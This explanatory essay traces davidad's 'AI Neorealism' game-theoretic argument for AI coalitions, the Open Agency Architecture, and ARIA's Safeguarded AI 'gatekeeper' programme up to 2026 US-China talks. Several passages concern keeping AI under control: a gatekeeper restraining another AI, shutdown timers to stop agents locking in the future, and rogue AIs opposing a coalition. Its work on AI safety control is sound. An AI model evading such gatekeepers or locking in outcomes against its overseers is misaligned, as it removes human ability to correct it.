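*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, puts the threshold much lower. If a player would gain *g* by winning alone rather than keeping the agreement, and would lose *l* in a catastrophe, cheating stops being worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe exceeds *g*/(*g* + *l*). The threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How much a player would hate to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a player cannot lose to a rival that has paused.

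The same formula reproduces davidad's threshold almost exactly. In the 2024 model, a cheat stands to gain about 0.34 and lose about 0.66, so the loss from catastrophe is only about twice the gain from winning. The two thresholds differ because the authors make different assumptions about how bad the end of the world would be. A head of state who thinks of it as the loss of all future income may be deterred only if the risk is at least a third, while one who thinks of everybody's children may be deterred by a very small risk.

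Even in a stag hunt, coalition members need a way to reassure one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust each other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the 2026 post quotes, thought any such deal "extremely unstable" because breaking it would be too easy and a lead of a few months might become permanent.

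Verification among the members also doesn't stop an outsider from racing. In the table, a player who stays safe while somebody else races gets 0.08. So an adequate coalition must either be able to keep outsiders from racing, for example by controlling the supply of chips, or be so far ahead that it can go slowly and still finish first.

### Rivals who care who gains more

Neorealism, the theory behind the post's title, contains a well-known objection to the post's criterion. Waltz argued that insecure states ask who will gain more from a deal, not whether both will gain, because one side may later use its larger gain against the other. Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 as a formula in which a state's satisfaction is its own payoff minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own.

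We can apply this to the three developers with equal shares, assuming that the leader also values being ahead, at the same rate. In a race without risk, the leader expects 65 and its rivals expect 47.5 on average, a lead of 17.5. The joint plan would remove this lead. If *k* is 0.5, the risk at which the leader joins rises from 12 to 23 per cent, and if *k* is 1, to 31 per cent. The smaller developers have even more reason to join, since the plan closes the gap. Concern about relative gains therefore makes it harder to recruit the leader, the member the coalition most needs.

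davidad can count such concerns among the leaders' actual preferences. The criterion then stays coherent but becomes harder to meet, and two rivals who cared about nothing but the gap between them could never both gain from any deal. However, rivals like that wouldn't mind a catastrophe that killed them both. Few leaders are so single-minded, and extinction is a loss that neither side can turn into an advantage.

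### What the leaders would have to know

The criterion describes what leaders would prefer if they were well-informed, but actual leaders will decide based on what they believe. If the true risk is 30 per cent and the leader in the example believes it is 2 per cent, the plan meets the criterion but the leader rejects it. The phrase about feasibility limits this problem by excluding knowledge that nobody could get in time, but it gives no guidance on what a leader should believe when experts disagree. Even davidad's own estimates of doom, which cover more than the risk of a race, would lead to opposite decisions. A leader who used the 2022 figure for *q* would join, but one who used 5 per cent would value the race at 61.75 and refuse an equal share.

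More information can also prevent an agreement. Suppose the three developers don't know who is ahead, so each expects to win one time in three. Each then values the race at 53.3 even if it carries no risk, and all of them prefer the joint plan at 57. If they learn their positions, the leader rejects the plan unless the risk is above 12 per cent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reports a similar result from a formal model of AI races, where racers knowing more about their positions can raise the overall risk of disaster. davidad's argument depends on leaders being well-informed about the danger, which is different from being well-informed about each other.

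### People without a vote

The criterion counts only the preferences of decision-makers, not those of everyone affected. A plan that benefited three companies making the decision but left the rest of humanity poorer would pass. This is a reasonable test of whether a plan is politically possible, but davidad calls it the ultimate criterion for the "goodness" of a strategy. Only the word "ethically" in the core question protects everyone else. Later that month, davidad made this protection somewhat more concrete by suggesting that a formal safety requirement should guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

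The coalition may be able to do this and still gain. At a race risk of 30 per cent, the three developers together expect 112 from racing and 171 from the joint plan, so they could give up to 59 to other people without being worse off than if they raced. At 2 per cent, they could give away only about 14. They can give more to everyone else when they think the race is more dangerous, but the criterion doesn't make them do so.

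Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a stakeholder. Kolly and Segerie list countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies and future generations among the candidates, and ask how anyone would represent them, weight them and measure what each would gain or lose.

### davidad's reply in 2023

davidad addressed some of these points in a governance annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation. The Open Agency Architecture was to collect goals from many stakeholders and calculate a bargain between them. davidad conceded that this would not directly govern AI research, but thought it would help. Decision-makers will find it easier to join a coalition if they can see how it will govern the result, in a way that is better for everyone than the status quo. Regulators could defend the plan as fair and not only as safe, and people would have something to aim for as well as a disaster to avert.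 Different laboratories are good at different parts of the work, so davidad thought it would suit a shared programme like the International Space Station better than one like the Manhattan Project. Early versions might even help the parties agree on how to divide money and computing power for research. davidad added that the plan's supporters would have to say who gets the most bargaining power, and suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives.

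In the annex, davidad also acknowledges that the argument about joining a coalition relies on decision-makers believing that "even if they win, the chance of existential catastrophe is nontrivial". He was more optimistic than some that this belief was already widespread and that others would come to share it.

There is evidence that many leaders consider the risk nontrivial. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the risk is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably "non-negligible". But "nontrivial" may not be enough. A leader who puts the risk at 10 per cent would refuse an equal share in the three-developer example and would break the agreement in davidad's model. Such a leader would keep the agreement only if catastrophe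 seemed at least nine times as bad as winning seemed good.

The plan may also require greater sacrifices than these examples suggest. Kolly and Segerie expected that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and warned that the plan could fail rapidly if they did not all agree. A later reviewer of their post doubted that such a halt was politically feasible, even if the technical parts worked. One of the two authors later called international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought".

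Decision-makers can also stop believing in the danger. The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to its July 2026 interview with davidad attributes the end of hopes for a slowdown deal between the United States and China partly to alignment going well. This matches the prediction from the three-developer example that the leader goes back to racing once *q* falls far enough. davidad still thought agreements to restrict misuse were possible, such as keeping the strongest models behind filters instead of publishing their weights. A leader gives up much less under such an agreement because it can sign and stay ahead.

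## How the ideas passed into the Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI

On 20 December 2022, five days after publishing *AI Neorealism*, davidad published a post on the Open Agency Architecture (OAA). The post begins by repeating the core question of *AI Neorealism* and presents the OAA as a first attempt at answering it. Under the OAA, AI would help people build a mathematical model of the world and write down what must not happen in it. AI would then search for a plan of action, and nobody would carry out a plan without a proof that it was safe according to the model.

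The Open Agency Architecture takes its name and many of its broad ideas from Eric Drexler of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. His *The Open Agency Model* argued against picturing advanced AI as a single agent that plans in secret and pursues its own goals. When a factory is built, different people propose designs, criticise them, choose between them, build the factory and audit the accounts. Drexler thought AI systems could fill most of these roles under human direction, and that each system could be as capable as anyone liked, because their roles would be separate even if their abilities overlapped. davidad kept this separation, but relied on mathematical proof where Drexler relied on independent critics.

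### From a model of the world to a policy

First, AI "modellers" propose pieces of a formal description of the world. People review each piece, much as programmers review one another's code. Some modellers look for events that the description allows but that would astonish a scientist, since these may reveal a mistake.

Other AI systems, the "elicitors", help stakeholders express what they want in the same formal language. They also look for outcomes that meet every stated wish but that people would still hate. For example, someone who asked only that nobody die might learn that the request permits locking everybody up.

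Reinforcement learning inside the model then produces policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. A checking program tries to prove a limit on how likely each policy is to break the requirements. Stakeholders settle on one policy, which runs for a limited time and assigns tasks to narrower agents with shorter deadlines. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the main policy and a minute for the narrow agents. davidad wrote that the founders might give the main policy decades, which would make a mistake in it much harder to correct.

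### Four hypotheses

The plan works only if four hypotheses are true. One of them, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, is that people can build a model that is accurate enough for planning an end to the acute risk period and that some group of humans fully understands. Where scientists cannot agree on a probability, the model keeps a set of candidates, and a plan must be safe under all of them. Suppose three rival theories put a plan's chance of disaster at 0.1, 0.5 and 4 per cent, and scientists give them weights of 50, 45 and 5 per cent. The weighted average is about 0.5 per cent, so the plan would pass a limit of 1 per cent. It fails under davidad's rule because one theory puts the chance at 4 per cent. The rule applies to the world the same pessimism that *AI Neorealism* applied to training. The mathematics comes from infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed.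 As Kolly and Segerie point out, it offers no protection against possibilities that nobody has thought of.

The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can write a list of achievable conditions that make existential safety very likely. davidad hoped to base the list on boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. A rule against crossing boundaries would forbid violence and pandemics. It wouldn't help to cure cancer, which grows inside the boundary, but the plan only has to prevent catastrophe. The rule covers some catastrophes on davidad's own list better than others. It would need a good deal of refinement to cover superpersuasion, which reaches people through their eyes and ears as any conversation does, or the economic squeeze, in which every trade is voluntary.

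The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is that computers will be able to prove that the required limits hold for trained networks. AI's guesses can speed up the search for a proof but cannot make a false proof pass. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, although for agents trained by reinforcement learning they still worked only in simple environments.

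This hypothesis also includes the success criterion from *AI Neorealism*. Verification must become feasible soon enough that switching to the plan would be a strong Pareto improvement for an implementation-adequate coalition, so a method that worked perfectly but arrived after the race was over would fail.

The last of the four, the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, is that deadlines like the shutdown timer can stop capable agents from locking in the future. davidad was "pretty confident" of it.

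davidad expected that if any of the hypotheses was false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be a flop instead of a catastrophe. This is convincing for model-checking, because without a proof nobody deploys anything. It is less convincing for the hypotheses about the model and the list. If the model leaves out a way to make a pathogen, or the list leaves out a way to lose everything, the proof may still succeed, and people may notice the gap only once the policy is running.

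### A bargain and then a vote

A program called the bargaining solver chooses between safe policies by calculating each policy's value to each stakeholder and selecting a Pareto-optimal bargain. The stakeholders then compare this bargain with a forecast of the status quo and decide, perhaps by weighted majority, whether to deploy it.

davidad did not specify a formula. A standard one, which John Nash proposed, multiplies together everybody's gains over the status quo and picks the policy with the largest product. Suppose the status quo is worth 40 to each of three stakeholders:

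| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 45 | 185 | 2,500 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 60 | 190 | 12,500 |
| C | 100 | 80 | 30 | 210 | excluded, as Cal loses |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal, since moving from any one to another would hurt somebody. Ann and Ben would both vote for C over B, but C leaves Cal worse off than the status quo. Nash's formula excludes C and picks B. Because the stakeholders vote only on whether to deploy the bargain, Ann and Ben can reject B but cannot replace it with C.

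This would protect minorities better than the criterion in *AI Neorealism*, which requires gains only for a coalition of decision-makers. But it protects only people included in the calculation as stakeholders, so if Cal is left out, C easily comes out ahead.

### What critics said

Below the OAA post, davidad answered objections he expected from Nate Soares of MIRI. One was that the plan would "route around the central problem" of alignment. davidad agreed that it would, if the central problem is building a system humanity would be happy to defer to forever, because he meant the OAA only as a stopgap.

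A commenter replied that the central problem is more modest. It is to build a system that gains whatever new understanding an impressive task requires, without killing you. The OAA cannot avoid that problem, because some part of it has to supply the ingenuity. The commenter saw a risk of a shell game, in which the dangerous ability always turns out to be in some other box of the diagram. davidad answered that the modelling stage would mostly consolidate known science, and that the ingenuity belonged in the engineering stage, whose products would have to pass the proofs. This answer places the danger in the engineering stage, but it makes the whole plan depend on getting the proofs. Soares, whom Kolly and Segerie quote, was sceptical of davidad's technical hopes, but thought it rare for anyone to have such hopes along with a plan that might be feasible if they came true.

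Another commenter illustrated the plan with the task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without any other large effect. The AI would have to find a policy and prove that the policy would do this. The commenter argued that if the method could work at all, it should also work on a very small example. davidad agreed and said that a demonstration was on his list.

About two years after the 2023 explanation, one of its two authors reviewed it and said the complete lack of prototypes was the main obstacle to recommending such plans to policymakers. The missing work included an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", meant as a toy world for testing the mathematics. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year said they had no idea what this could mean and that Kosoy couldn't guess either.

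davidad thought the world-model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Another reviewer found this very implausible. To this reviewer, running a factory that makes robots seemed the least an AI would have to do to be useful, but the reviewer did not believe that anyone could prove such a factory safe by this method.

davidad's 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution contains a partial answer. The world-model is not a simulator that must predict the weather 15 years ahead. It supports narrower claims, for example that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent. Good scientific theories are short, even though a good engineering design may have billions of parts, so people could check the assumptions behind a proof that was itself too long for anyone to follow. davidad also described a safe factory,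 but it makes protective masks, and the proof has to show only that its robots make masks and not drones. That is much easier than the reviewer's case, because a mask does nothing after it leaves the factory and a robot may do almost anything.

### The gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the plan through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme and made davidad the programme's director. In his 2024 programme thesis, he replaced the original, more ambitious architecture with a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Adapted frontier models would help experts write the world-model and the safety requirements, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. If the system could not verify the main controller's behaviour, a more cautious backup would take over.

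The OAA described a policy that might build infrastructure across the planet. The programme aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which davidad wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others, describes the wider family of methods that includes the gatekeeper.

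The demonstration was also meant to change what the main players expect from the safe path. Dalrymple supposed that they currently expect it to take 30 years and to earn only 3 per cent of unrestricted AI's profits in the meantime, and that after a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6 per cent. At the thesis's discount rate, this would raise the share of total value that they expect to keep from about 23 to 54 per cent.

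In the thesis's two-player model, each player expects 0.28 from a race. If both take the safe path, they currently expect 0.23 each, so they would rather race even if they could bind each other to an agreement. After the programme, they would expect 0.53 each from the safe path, which is also more than the 0.50 a player would expect from cheating on a rival that took it. *AI Neorealism* asked what decision-makers would prefer if they were well-informed, and the programme was supposed to inform them.

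In the thesis, davidad still distrusted trained systems, worried about misuse and considered what powerful players would accept, as he had in the post. He also kept the bargaining, as a research topic for social scientists. His criterion was stricter than the original, because the players had to want to keep the agreement as well as gain from it. The list of five catastrophes was less prominent, and the factors in the model were accidents, misuse and lost income instead. davidad stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as the name of a particular plan, though he still considered Safeguarded AI to be an open agency architecture.

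### The roadmap and the pivot

Under the roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's explanation, the leading laboratories would formally agree after some early experiments, ideally in late 2024 or 2025 and no later than 2028, to invest more in the OAA. The prospect of an international consortium to build it should be credible by 2029, because otherwise people who wanted faster progress would see the plan as a slowdown.

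A later reviewer of the explanation thought the laboratories' agreement was "almost here", because davidad had ARIA funding and a manifesto with famous co-authors. This was optimistic, since neither commits a laboratory to anything.

ARIA has stopped planning around the deadlines, although they have not passed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand that November. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded davidad's expectations, and he expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary skills without a specialised team. The £18 million set aside for that work went instead to open-source tools for writing formal models and checking proofs. The change had little to do with politics and was encouraging for the model-checking hypothesis.

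ARIA's next decision, which bears more directly on the coalition, was to drop a planned round of funding for power grids, supply chains and other physical systems and turn to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available.

By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, was its director and davidad was a technical adviser. In her revised thesis, Ammann judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and she made society's resilience the new aim. A power grid with verified software is harder to attack whether or not other countries adopt gatekeepers, so this work can succeed without an implementation-adequate coalition. But it achieves less, because a dangerous AI could still attack something else.

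In 2022 davidad expected the technical work to take five to ten years, while the AI executive Connor Leahy expected 30 to 60. In the 2026 interview davidad still considered the work to be on track, but said it would have had to be ready already to keep people from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. By that account, the "soon enough" part of the model-checking hypothesis has turned out to be false, whether or not the mathematics works out.

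### Why davidad gave up on a slowdown

davidad had argued for international governance at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In their written conversation, Vals and davidad discussed why he no longer saw much hope in it. Governments had lost much of their appetite for AI safety and for cooperation. More fundamentally, davidad thought that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and China's progress in making chips had made the spread of dangerous AI unavoidable.

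Both developments make it harder for any coalition to be adequate. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so even a coalition with nearly all the world's computing power could not stop everyone else from using it. Control over chips was the most promising way to restrain outsiders, because the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In the July 2026 interview, davidad cited a Reuters report of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" to break that dependence. He argued that even if the project eventually fails, China's leaders have less reason to accept limits on a race they might win as long as they have good reason to believe it will succeed.

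The argument about chips is strongest against a coalition that leaves China out. If the United States and China were both members, neither would need to control the other's chips, provided that each could verify the other's activity. But davidad is also pessimistic about verification, because a data centre can be hidden under a mountain and, unlike a nuclear test, sends no detectable signal through the air or ground.

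davidad also thinks that coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk was 50 per cent or more, and that the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024. In the thesis's model, even the safe path that players would expect after a successful programme is worth less to them than an open race if the risk of an accident is below about 3 per cent.

### A coalition of AIs

davidad's new hope is a coalition whose members are mostly AIs. He expects many well-aligned AIs and some rogue ones. The good ones will want similar things and can work together, while each rogue AI will be bad "in its own way". To cooperate, the good AIs must be able to prove things to one another, and davidad now sees this as a main use for Safeguarded AI's tools. One of them is Kolm, a database that checks proofs as large numbers of agents build them.

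The coalition would have between 5 and 31 centres of power, enough that one defector could not ruin it and few enough to agree on changes to its rules. davidad remembers this range from an analysis he never wrote up. The coalition would need to recruit the buyers of AI services, mainly companies, rather than the laboratories. The buyers would send their agents because it would be profitable, and the agents would spend part of their time on public goods such as verified operating systems.

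Members of the new coalition should still join out of self-interest, but the coalition now has to survive attacks from those who don't use AI safely, whereas the old one had to get everyone with enough computing power to do so. It therefore depends on defence being possible. davidad thinks that it is in cybersecurity, and that masks and air filtering could make it possible against biological weapons. He concedes that the balance between attack and defence currently isn't great and that the coalition is probably a year or two away. In *AI Neorealism* the security dilemma arose because technology favoured attack, and an alliance of well-meaning AIs would not change that by itself.

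davidad admits that he has no firm account of how the coalition would start. His model for it is Moltbook, a platform where people's AI agents could meet, but many users withdrew their agents when they gained nothing from it. Proofs also solve only part of the commitment problem. They can show that a piece of software meets its specification, but not that the AI which wrote it will keep a promise next year. And davidad expects armed forces to avoid such AIs, which would refuse to do what armies most want, so the rivals in the security dilemma would remain outside.

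### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments have since done somewhat more than davidad's remarks to Vals suggest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue that would meet by November. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also promise a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement uses "AI".

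On 19 November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

A dialogue, an incident channel and unspecified guardrails don't limit how fast anyone may build more powerful AI. They are consistent with davidad's view in July that the United States and China could cooperate on AI but would not agree to slow down. They also fall short of the agreement he still hoped for, under which both would stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. The incident channel may be the most useful part, since it gives each side a way to reassure the other. But just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, which gives China another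 reason to make its own chips.
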